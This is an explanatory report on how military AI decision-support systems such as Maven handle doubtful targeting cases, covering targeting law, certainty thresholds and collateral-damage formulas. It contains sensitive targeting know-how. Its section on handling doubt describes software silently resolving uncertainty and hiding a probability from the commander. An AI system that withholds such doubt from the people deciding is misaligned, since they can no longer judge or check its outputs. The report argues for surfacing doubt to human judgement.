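# Referring uncertain targeting cases to human judgement in military decision-support AI

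## How AI decision support fits into the choice of targets

Armed forces choose targets through a staff process in which analysts find and describe possible targets, lawyers advise on them, and a commander approves the attacks. Software has helped with this work for decades. Since 2017 the US military has been adding AI that searches drone video and satellite images for objects of interest, ranks possible targets and proposes ways to strike them. Some cases are doubtful because the building may be civilian, the intelligence about it may be years old, or the expected harm to the people next door may be too great. Lawyers, engineers and psychologists have all worked on parts of the question of whether the software or a person should settle such doubts.

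### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and recommends options, but leaves the decision to a person. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish three functions: describing, such as filtering reports and pointing out the relevant ones; predicting, such as where enemy troops will move; and recommending a course of action or a target. A system may perform all three functions or only some of them.

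Decision support systems are older than modern AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program follows a fixed formula, so the same input always gives the same output, and an officer can check the calculation by hand. AI-based systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. An image classifier also labels every picture it receives, however odd, unless its builders have given it a way to abstain.

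Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Blanchard and Bruun locate the practical difference in what happens after a mistake. An autonomous weapon that takes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. That person is the safeguard, so it matters a great deal whether he or she can see that the output is in doubt.

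The same hardware can sometimes serve as either decision support or an autonomous weapon. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the classification may have to depend on how a system is used. The distinction is also less clear when an operator approves everything that appears on the screen, because the operator still formally decides but adds very little to the machine's choice. For this reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support", which implies that the software strengthens human judgement when it sometimes appears to weaken it.

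### What the law asks of every attack

Three rules of the law of war govern the choice of a target. Distinction permits attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attack that kills civilians can therefore be lawful, and proportionality depends on what the commander could expect beforehand. The rule of precautions in attack requires planners and commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target and reduce civilian harm. If they learn that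 the target is not a lawful military objective, they must call off the attack or suspend it.

The words "in the circumstances at the time" make the age of information legally relevant. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for joint targeting, gives the example of enemy troops taking up position in a school or a shop, which makes the building a military objective. If the troops leave, the building may stop being one, even if it looks the same from the outside.

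### One target through the six phases

The doctrine divides targeting into six phases, which can overlap and repeat. The 2018 edition describes older software than the military now runs, but it sets out in detail who does what. In an invented example, a joint force, made up of units from several services under one commander, wants to stop an adversary from moving missiles by road. A military database lists a warehouse on the edge of a town as a store for missile fuel. An analyst last checked the building eight years ago.

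In phase 1 the commander sets the objectives and the targeting guidance, which covers which kinds of target come first, the criteria for identifying them, and who may validate them. Legal advisers interpret the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and how forces may fight. Software has a modest role in this phase. Targeting staff use it to search databases for entries that fit the objectives, and a search for fuel sites returns the warehouse. Blanchard and Bruun regard AI support for setting objectives as more of an aspiration than a reality so far.

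In phase 2, target development, a database entry becomes a target. Analysts work out what the warehouse contributes to the adversary's fuel supply and how badly its loss would hurt the adversary. Software compiles an electronic folder on it from databases and image stores, and AI systems can also nominate targets by finding correlations across many kinds of data. Two human checks follow. The first, vetting, is optional. The commander can ask the intelligence agencies to look again at targets that run a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would overload the agencies and take effort away from the risky cases. The agencies' answers clarify the risk and uncertainty but do not bind the commander. In the second check, validation, a board or similar body confirms that the target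 fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

The doctrine has therefore had a way to handle doubtful cases since well before the current generation of AI. Its weakness is that someone must first recognise a case as doubtful. The warehouse will go to vetting only if someone notices that its entry is eight years old and thinks that this matters.

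During phase 3, specialists called weaponeers match weapons to the target. Their software predicts the damage from inputs such as the building's size and hardness and the altitude and angle of the drop. Trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage, the harm to civilians and civilian property. Under the doctrine, the decision to authorise a strike or refer it higher cannot rest on a number alone. If concern about collateral damage exceeds a set threshold, the case goes to the secretary of defense or the president. All of this work relies on the building having been identified correctly. If the warehouse has become a covered market, the casualty estimate will also be wrong, and better modelling of the blast will not correct it.

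In phase 4, staff present the commander with a prioritised list of targets and a plan for striking them, which the commander approves, rejects or amends. Software supplies summaries and damage estimates, matches aircraft and munitions to targets, and later sends the approved list to the units. The commander still judges proportionality, with legal advice. Intelligence agencies should also have a chance to raise their concerns again, especially if a long time has passed since validation. But this safeguard can miss old intelligence because it counts time from validation. If a board validated the warehouse last Tuesday using an eight-year-old observation, the target would appear up to date.

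Phase 5 is mission planning and execution. Units confirm that the target still serves the objective and that its location is accurate, and they seek positive identification by sight or with sensors. AI can help track a moving target or compare the available weapons. When a target appears at short notice, the staff do the same work in hours or less. The general standards stay the same, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that such targets may get a less detailed description before the strike. Lawyers should be available throughout. Phase 5 is the last chance to call off the attack if new intelligence shows that the warehouse is not a lawful objective.

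After the strike, in phase 6, analysts assess the result and may recommend another. They can confirm that a building's roof collapsed without learning what was under it. Software extracts data from their reports and updates the databases used in the next round of targeting.

The doctrine's appendix on automation calls targeting software "decision support technology" and encourages commanders to automate where they can. In a passage that closely fits the warehouse, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also warn that weather data can pass from machine to machine until it reaches a user who does not know its weaknesses or whether a specialist has reviewed it. People could then make risky targeting decisions based on "inaccurate or expired information".

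### The Maven Smart System

US forces now do most of this work through the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting and intelligence platform built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google withdrew from the project a year later after its employees protested. The fullest public description of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The sources include drone video, satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, also lists troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains.

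The Pentagon's Maven system brings the information for choosing and striking targets together on one map. Its computer-vision models search video and satellite feeds and draw a yellow box around each possible target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detection, compares the aircraft or other assets that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* lists three core functions: generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage. The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data.

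Defense One reported in March 2026 that Pentagon policy still required humans to select all targets. According to CSIS, analysts review and validate the labels that the AI attaches to objects, and the interface lets them do this quickly. CSIS infers that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but the validation of labels is not enough to support that claim. An analyst can confirm that an object looks like a warehouse, but a glance at the image may not show whether the warehouse still stores missile fuel.

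Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were added later, on top of the other modules. They let users ask questions in plain language, search documents they have uploaded, and look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. Until this year the model was Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of its influence differ somewhat. Defense One describes it as a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate the other modules and does not itself recommend targets. A former technology chief for Maven, cited by CSIS, said that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Both accounts can be true, and a model can affect the choice of a target without recommending one, for example if its summary leaves out the date of an observation.

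Claude is being phased out of the system. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreements to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS, writing before the change, found it unclear which, if any, would supply Maven.

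*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after a campaign against Iran in which US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. Since 1 October, Marine Corps units at every level have been able to obtain accounts for their personnel. Many users never choose a target, since Maven now also serves logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). The total is therefore a poor guide to how many people check targets, though it does show how far the military has come to depend on the platform.

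### Three things a system can do with doubt

Suppose the software has two pieces of evidence about the warehouse: the eight-year-old entry, which lists it as a fuel store, and a recent satellite image, which shows a new fence and a row of parked cars. The model estimates a 70 per cent chance that the building is still a fuel store. A similarly outdated record preceded the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

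The system can resolve the doubt itself. It classifies the warehouse as a fuel store, the more likely answer, and puts it on the target list with a rank and a proposed weapon. The user does not see the 30 per cent chance that it is something else. The system can also resolve the doubt the other way and leave the building off the list, in which case a real fuel store may survive without anyone having decided to spare it. Some of this is unavoidable, because every image contains small ambiguities and a system that reported them all would be useless.

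The system can flag the doubt by keeping the warehouse on the list with a notice that nobody has confirmed its function for eight years and that a recent image shows changes. A person can then order new imagery, send the case to vetting, take the building off the list, or read the notice and proceed.

Alternatively, the system can withhold a recommendation, proposing no attack on the warehouse until an analyst has established what the building now is. This takes time, and if the warehouse does hold missile fuel, the adversary may move it in the meantime. The user also needs to know that the system is holding the case back, and why. Otherwise the user can't distinguish the warehouse from a building that the software has classified as harmless.

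Flagging and withholding are both forms of escalation, which here means passing a case to a person, or to a more senior person, for judgement, not worsening a conflict. If everyone is too busy to review it, a flagged case goes forward, while a withheld case waits. This difference matters a good deal for an object normally used for civilian purposes, which the law presumes to be civilian in case of doubt.

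A real system can combine all three, resolving small doubts, flagging larger ones and withholding a recommendation in the worst cases. This requires thresholds, which developers and staff may set months before the warehouse is considered as a target. The commander who approves the strike may never learn what those thresholds are.

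## Doubt about whether a person or object may be attacked

The law of war sets no numerical limit on doubt, so the people who set those thresholds cannot copy them from it. Its main rules on doubtful targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies to international armed conflicts. More than 170 states have joined the treaty. Although the United States is not one of them, it accepts many of the treaty's targeting rules as customary law, which binds states because they follow it and regard it as binding.

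### What the treaty requires

Under Article 50(1), anyone whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as places of worship, homes and schools. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using such an object to make an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not. These two provisions form the doubt rule.

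The presumption for objects has gaps. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, point out that it excludes means of transport, communication facilities and other installations that do not serve purely civilian purposes. It also concerns only an object's current use, so it does not apply when an attacker argues that a building is a military objective because of its location or because the enemy intends to use it later. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) think it self-evident that doubt can rule out an attack on these objects too, but the text of Article 52(3) does not establish this.

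Article 57(2) applies whether or not anyone is in doubt. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Feasible means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. The United Kingdom used that definition in a statement on ratifying the treaty, and William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, calls it generally accepted in his commentary for the same Articles of War series. The attacking force must also call off or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target has special protection or is no military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. This duty lasts until the weapon lands, and the treaty does not limit it to planners and commanders.

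For decision-support systems, the duty to verify may matter more than the doubt rule, because the doubt rule applies only when somebody has a doubt. In the warehouse example, the software could have settled a 30 per cent doubt without showing it to the user. A commander who saw no sign of uncertainty on the target list would then have no reason to apply the doubt rule, but would still have a duty to verify. Boothby reads the law as requiring decision-makers to consider all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which would seem to include a probability stored in the force's own computers.

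### How much doubt triggers the presumption

Few people think that the slightest doubt forbids an attack. Schmitt and Schauss argue that this reading would contradict how states have fought for as long as the principle of distinction has existed. But the diplomats who negotiated the treaty between 1974 and 1977 did not agree on how much doubt should rule out an attack. Australia proposed presuming that a person is a civilian until his status was otherwise established. Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted the presumption to end once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act. The conference adopted neither proposal. It also did not accept an exception for buildings in the contact zone, where opposing troops face each other, although its rapporteur warned against a rule that "we know in advance is unlikely to be lived up to".

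The delegates replaced "presumed" with "considered" in Article 50(1). Nasu and Watts take this as a sign that the delegates wanted something less legalistic for soldiers than a formal presumption. Bothe, Partsch and Solf, who took part in the conference, treat the two words as equivalent in their commentary. According to the conference records, the delegates made the change to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war, so the wording is weak evidence for any particular threshold.

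The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have mandated to protect people in armed conflict, has not offered a threshold either. Schmitt and Schauss quote three of its publications. Its commentary on the treaty applies the presumption to people who have committed no hostile act but whose status seems doubtful, and says forces should treat them as civilians until they have more information. Its 2005 study of customary law has no separate rule on doubt, but calls for a careful assessment of whether there are enough indications to justify an attack and adds that "one cannot automatically attack anyone who might appear dubious". In 2009 the ICRC tied the standard to the certainty a force can reasonably achieve, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do to its own troops or to protected people.

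Several states have qualified the rule. The United Kingdom declared on ratification that the presumption for persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information from all sources. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. France made a similar reservation about that duty. Nasu and Watts report that Norway's military manual calls for weighing the doubt against the consequences of not attacking, and Denmark's describes cases in which the presumption does not apply.

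The British and ICRC positions are closer than they look, since both take account of danger to the attacker's troops. But on the British view, moderate doubt does not prevent an attack, while according to the ICRC's study, the attacker should have positive indications that the person is a lawful target. That difference would affect many of the cases that a targeting system ranks in the middle.

### The US Law of War Manual before and after July 2023

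The original 2015 text of the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual denied that the doubt rule was customary law. It asserted that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". In doubtful cases, commanders could act on the information they had, but they had to decide in good faith and could not attack on the basis of "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". The department argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and reward enemies who hide among civilians.

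This position was awkward for the department from the start because the United States had joined a protocol on landmines that repeats Article 52(3) word for word. In 1997 the government had also told the Senate that this obligation was already customary law for all weapons. In his contribution to the Articles of War series, Schmitt recalls that he and two colleagues called the manual's denial "clearly mistaken" in 2016, but the department did not change it that year.

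The US Defense Department updated its manual on 31 July 2023. Its announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This goes further than the treaty in one respect, because the presumption applies from the start of every decision, even when there is no doubt. Nasu and Watts object that soldiers must now regard everything around them as civilian until they have shown otherwise.

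On the decision to attack, the revised manual is more permissive than the treaty's wording. Commanders may attack "even if they have some doubt", provided that they decide in good faith on the available information, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other obligations to reduce civilian harm. There is no fixed standard of proof. What counts as reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Under the revised manual, then, an analyst who knows nothing about a building must treat it as civilian, but one who has some evidence of military use still faces the question that the treaty's negotiators left open.

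The revision's practical effect is uncertain. A 2019 handbook for the Army and Marine Corps already told troops to treat people and objects of doubtful status as civilian, for operational and policy reasons. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, finds the changes significant as legal interpretation but confusing to implement. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) predicts that the presumption could endanger civilians and warfighters. Schmitt supports the presumption but concedes that it might make troops too cautious. That concern is plausible, but so far it rests on argument. Nasu and Watts themselves ask whether anyone tested the presumption in realistic training.

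The revised manual lists measures against cognitive biases, such as training and red-teaming (having colleagues deliberately challenge a judgement), as examples of precautions that go beyond what the law requires. Boothby doubts this. He argues that if a force knows that a bias leads to misidentified targets, and knows of a measure that reduces it, then using that measure is part of doing everything feasible to verify a target. The same reasoning would apply to software that relies on a database whose entries are known to go out of date. If a simple check on the age of an entry would catch the problem, it is hard to argue that including the check is only a matter of policy.

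The 2023 text still appears to be current. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, cites its paragraph on the presumption as the US position. However, Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished the "civilian environment teams" meant to limit harm to civilians. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), citing an unreleased Pentagon report, adds that the department's centre for civilian protection lost most of its staff and got rid of a database of records while building an AI assistant meant to make the work faster. The presumption depends on the checking behind it, and fewer people are now available to do that.

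### A fixed level, a sliding scale or a reasonable belief

Some standards suggest a fixed level of certainty. US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan needed "positive identification" of a target, which their orders defined as reasonable certainty that the target was legitimate. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Schmitt and Schauss regard such rules as policy, which may be stricter than the law. They complain that the word "positive" misleads soldiers into thinking the law sets a fixed threshold.

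The law professor Geoffrey Corn has proposed several levels of certainty for attacks, borrowed from the American law of police searches. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack enemy soldiers and military equipment. Attacking an object normally used for civilian purposes would require probable cause, and attacking a civilian who seems to be taking part in hostilities would require a preponderance of the evidence. For unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities, Corn suggests something like clear and convincing proof.

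Adil Haque, another law professor, argues that an attacker must at least reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. This means that the evidence for this clearly outweighs the evidence against it and is solid enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises as the danger of sparing the person falls. In Haque's example, a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat to anyone, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a much larger number of people, reasonable belief is enough. The required certainty rises steeply because Haque thinks mistakenly killing an innocent person is morally worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one.

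Schmitt and Schauss drop the moral premise and balance military value directly against humanitarian risk. In their view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the law tolerates. In their formula, the value of the attack's desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, must exceed the value of the harm done if the target turns out to be civilian, multiplied by the probability of that harm. The probability of achieving the effect is the product of the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the weapon does the intended damage, and the degree to which the damage leads to the effect.

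A simplified version shows how the formula behaves. Let p be the probability that the target is military, B the value of the effect and H the value of the mistaken harm. Suppose that the weapon is equally likely to destroy the target in either case, and that destroying a real military target always has the desired effect. The condition is then

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + B).

The attacker needs more than a 50 per cent chance of being right if harm and benefit count equally, and more than 80 per cent if the harm counts four times as much. The 70 per cent estimate for the warehouse is enough only if the harm counts for less than about 2.3 times the benefit.

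The formula can also allow an attack on someone who is very probably a civilian. If the benefit counts nine times as much as the harm, any probability above 10 per cent that the target is lawful will do. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically and accept that speculation can never justify an attack, but nothing in the formula itself prevents this result, whereas Haque's minimum does. On this point Haque seems closer to the treaty, because a rule that protects people in case of doubt can hardly permit an attack on someone the attacker believes to be a civilian.

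International judges have used a third standard, the reasonable commander's belief. In the *Galić* case of 2003, a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, given the attacker's circumstances and information, to believe that the person is a combatant. Under a manual on air and missile warfare, written by a group of experts, the test is similarly whether the doubt would cause a reasonable attacker to hold back. Schmitt accepts this standard and treats the sliding scale as an account of how reasonable attackers think. Taken alone, the test is nearly circular, because it forbids attacks whenever a reasonable person would find the doubt too great. Its advantage is that a court can consider what the commander knew and how much time there was.

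None of these accounts gives a developer a number to program. Schmitt and Schauss admit that nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically, but their formula yields a threshold only if B and H have numerical values. Of Corn's levels, only preponderance has an obvious numerical meaning, which is more than 50 per cent. Haque asks both what the evidence suggests and how solid it is. A probability does not capture how solid it is, since a system could report 70 per cent on the basis of either one eight-year-old database entry or a week of drone video. The reasonable commander considers the danger to nearby troops and the time left to decide, which a developer cannot know months in advance.

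A force can still set a threshold for human review as a matter of policy. For example, it might require a person to review every case in which the model's confidence score (its estimate of how likely it is to be right) falls below 95 per cent. Such a rule determines whether a person must review a case, but a score above the threshold does not make an attack lawful.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about the law

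Better sensors may help determine whether a building is a school, but not whether a known use of the building makes it a military objective, because that is a question of law, not fact.

Suppose a man is known to keep the accounts of an armed group. The United States, like Schmitt and Schauss, holds that forces may attack any member of such a group. The ICRC holds that they may attack only members with a continuous combat function, which the bookkeeper lacks. It therefore considers him a civilian, whom forces may attack only while he takes a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers also disagree about when that period begins and ends. More drone footage of him at work would not settle these disagreements, because they are about the law.

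Factual doubt and legal doubt should therefore go to different people. An analyst can reduce factual doubt by ordering new images or consulting another source. Legal doubt should go to a legal adviser, but a general legal question, such as who counts as a member of an armed group, should go to the government whose forces are fighting, because otherwise two units in the same force might apply different definitions. A government can settle a general question in advance and have the software apply the answer, but the officers who use the software should then know what that answer is.

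Questions of fact and judgement are often mixed in practice. The question under Article 52(3) is whether an object "is being used" (a fact) to make "an effective contribution to military action" (a judgement). If soldiers slept in a school for one night and left, the facts may be clear but the school's classification still arguable. A system that reports an 85 per cent chance that a building is a "military objective" has merged the two, so the user cannot tell whether to request another image or legal advice. The system would be more useful if it estimated the chance that the building stores fuel and left the legal classification to a person. This would also fit the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which states that a human must determine whether an object is a military objective, and that computer outputs may inform that determination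 but not replace it.

### Three cases

A drone shows a man with a rifle crossing a farmyard in a region where insurgents operate. No troops are nearby. Schmitt and Schauss discuss a similar case, in which an armed man walking towards an insurgent camp might be a member of the group or might carry a weapon because the area is lawless. There is even less evidence that the man on the farm is an insurgent. If an attack is being considered, the law requires further checks, and it prohibits the attack if they find nothing beyond the rifle. The positions of the ICRC, the revised US manual and Haque would all lead to this result.

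If the man opens fire on a patrol, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and the patrol may shoot back. The case is harder if he takes cover behind a wall overlooking the road as a patrol approaches. Further observation may not be feasible then, and a referral to headquarters might come too late to help. The danger to the patrol counts under both the British declaration and the ICRC's guidance, and the law leaves the decision to the reasonable judgement of whoever has to make it.

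The presumption in Article 52(3) probably does not apply to a bridge used by both civilians and troops, because the bridge is part of the transport network and serves everyone who crosses it. The duty to verify still applies, so staff must find out whether troops use the bridge or will use it, and then judge whether destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. Schmitt and Schauss mention a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross, but whose loss might make no meaningful difference to them. An image-recognition system can count the vehicles on a bridge, but the military advantage of destroying it depends on what other crossings exist and on both sides' plans.

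This case should therefore go to a higher commander who knows the wider operation and has legal advice. If that commander cannot identify a definite military advantage, the bridge is not a military objective and the force may not attack it. If there is one, civilian traffic does not by itself protect the bridge, but the commander must weigh the expected harm to the people on it against that advantage under the proportionality rule.

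Article 52(3) names schools, and a school does not become part of a military base by being next to one. The law forbids attacking the building unless current information shows that the enemy is using it for military purposes. If the only evidence is an old record listing the building as part of the base, planners must check the record against recent images before they approve a strike on the compound, since there is usually time to do so for a fixed site. If soldiers have moved into the school, the case should go to a commander and a lawyer, who must decide whether this use makes it a military objective and what harm to expect. If children seen in the yard after approval show that the building is a working school, the force must cancel or suspend the strike on it.

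The treaty's presumption alone might not protect such a school, because it applies only when there is doubt, and an analyst who trusts the old record has none. Even the stricter starting point in the US manual may not help, because the record is "information available" that indicates a military objective. Only the duty to verify requires the analyst to question the record. In Minab, according to Just Security, the US military had years to notice that the building had become a school.

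### Where escalation comes from

The treaty's rules on doubt and precautions do not mention escalation. An officer who has doubts about a target can comply with them by not attacking, without consulting anyone. Someone with doubts has a duty to pass the case on only if the attack may still go ahead and they cannot resolve the doubts alone.

When there is doubt about whether a target may be attacked, several duties imply escalation. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target must include asking a colleague who has better intelligence, if there is time. This duty falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack, so a doubt raised by an analyst or a system has to reach them before they can act on it. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack works only if someone who notices children in a schoolyard can quickly reach the person who can stop the strike. Because people must make the legal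 determination, a system that finds conflicting evidence about a target cannot fulfil that duty for them by picking the more likely answer.

The person who receives a case needs the information, legal advice or authority that the first person lacked. None of these duties requires seniority in itself, and the recipient will sometimes be another analyst with a newer photograph.

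## Doubt about whether civilian harm would be excessive

Suppose new evidence shows that the warehouse still holds missile fuel, so it is a lawful target, but a block of flats stands next to it. The commander has to decide whether the harm to the people in the flats would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the fuel. Some doubt would remain even if the commander knew exactly how many people would die.

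### Two estimates and a judgement

A proportionality decision requires estimates of civilian harm and military advantage, and a judgement about whether the harm would be excessive compared with the advantage. Software can help a lot with the harm estimate, which depends on facts such as how many people live in the flats, how many are at home at two in the afternoon and how far the blast will reach. Investigators can in principle check these facts after the strike.

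The military advantage is only partly a question of fact. A model of the adversary's fuel supply might predict that losing the warehouse will delay the missiles by three days. The value of that delay depends on the commander's plans. It may be worth a great deal if a troop convoy has to pass within range of the missiles this week, and almost nothing if the convoy has already passed.

Whether the harm is excessive is a value judgement. Deaths and days of delay have no common unit, so a program can compare them only if somebody has already set an exchange rate, such as one civilian death for every two days. The program would then apply that person's values to a case they never saw. Injuries and damage to civilian property also count as harm under the law, and would need their own exchange rates.

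The law gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. It relies on the standard of the reasonable military commander, which *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) explains as what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty allows commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement, so two reasonable commanders can agree on every fact, disagree about whether to strike, and both act lawfully. If a model's estimate of how many people are in the flats differs from a commander's, at least one of the estimates is wrong, but their assessments of whether the harm would be excessive can differ without either being wrong.

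### How a force estimates collateral damage

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) gives a detailed public account of the US method, although a classified version has since replaced it. Staff must answer five questions before an attack. Have they positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare them? If not, how many casualties will there be? Would the harm be excessive, and must a higher command make the decision?

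The analysis has up to five levels. At each level, an analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, where restrictions on the weapon usually make the area smaller. At level 4, for example, bombs must explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. A "low" estimate still leaves some risk. At the first three levels, it means an unprotected person standing outside the area has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound.

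Only level 5 produces a casualty figure. For each building in the hazard area, the analyst calculates

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

Staff estimate the number of people from a table of typical day and night densities for places such as homes, schools and shops, unless they have better information. For a building beside the target, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of it lies in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it.

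Suppose that the flats have 12,000 square feet of floor space, half of it in the outer part of the hazard area, with four people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day. The estimate is 6 × 4 × 0.25 = 6 casualties at night and 1.5 by day, which the analyst rounds up to 2. If a second measurement puts one corner of the block just inside the inner half of the hazard area, the factor rises from 0.25 to 1. This small change in the building's measured position quadruples the night estimate to 24 and raises the day estimate to 6.

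The total also leaves out harm from weapons that malfunction, harm to passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, and harm from secondary explosions, for which the Joint Chiefs of Staff give military fuel tanks as an example. For a warehouse full of missile fuel, the estimate may therefore omit the greatest danger to the neighbours. People inside the target count only if analysts have classified it as having both civilian and military uses, or know of human shields there. If analysts mistake a covered market for a warehouse, the total leaves out the shoppers. This gap is serious because, according to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

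The instruction warns commanders and analysts not to treat the values as "ground truth", and requires staff to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any measures to reduce the damage. An analyst who has no imagery less than 90 days old must present the additional risk to the commander. This requirement effectively flags uncertain cases for human judgement, and it is simple to automate.

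### Casualty cut-offs as escalation

For years, US staff compared the level 5 total with the non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value. Adams (2017), a military lawyer, defines this as the maximum number of possible civilian casualties that a decision-maker has the authority to accept in one strike. If the estimate exceeded the cut-off, the decision went to the highest levels of government, unless orders had delegated it. With a cut-off of five, the commander could have struck the warehouse on their own authority by day, when the estimate was two, but not at night, when it was six. With a cut-off of one, both strikes would have needed higher approval.

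This form of escalation is much older than current AI systems. The cut-off was never a legal limit. Two deaths can be excessive if the target is trivial, and a strike above the cut-off can be lawful if the target is important enough.

Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS), told Defense Daily in 2021 how the cut-offs began. On 7 October 2001, a US drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar with four people around him. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four were not civilians, although Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six could strike when four possible civilians were present, without the lawyers stopping the strike. If this one officer's recollection is right, the cut-off would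 have made it unnecessary to find out who the four people were, which is an odd remedy for doubt about their identity.

The limits varied widely. Defense Daily gives a limit of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Strikes could still kill civilians when the limit was zero. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, that killed civilians and, according to an official report, violated a limit of zero.

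During the campaign against ISIS, the power to approve riskier strikes moved down the chain of command. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reports that from autumn 2015 the Pentagon gave more authority to the general in charge of the war, because fleeting targets could escape while requests went to Central Command. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* adds that this general's deputy could also approve such strikes. Officials described to Military Times a sliding scale on which the permitted casualties depended on the target's value and location, so the rule at least took account of military advantage, unlike a single cut-off for every target.

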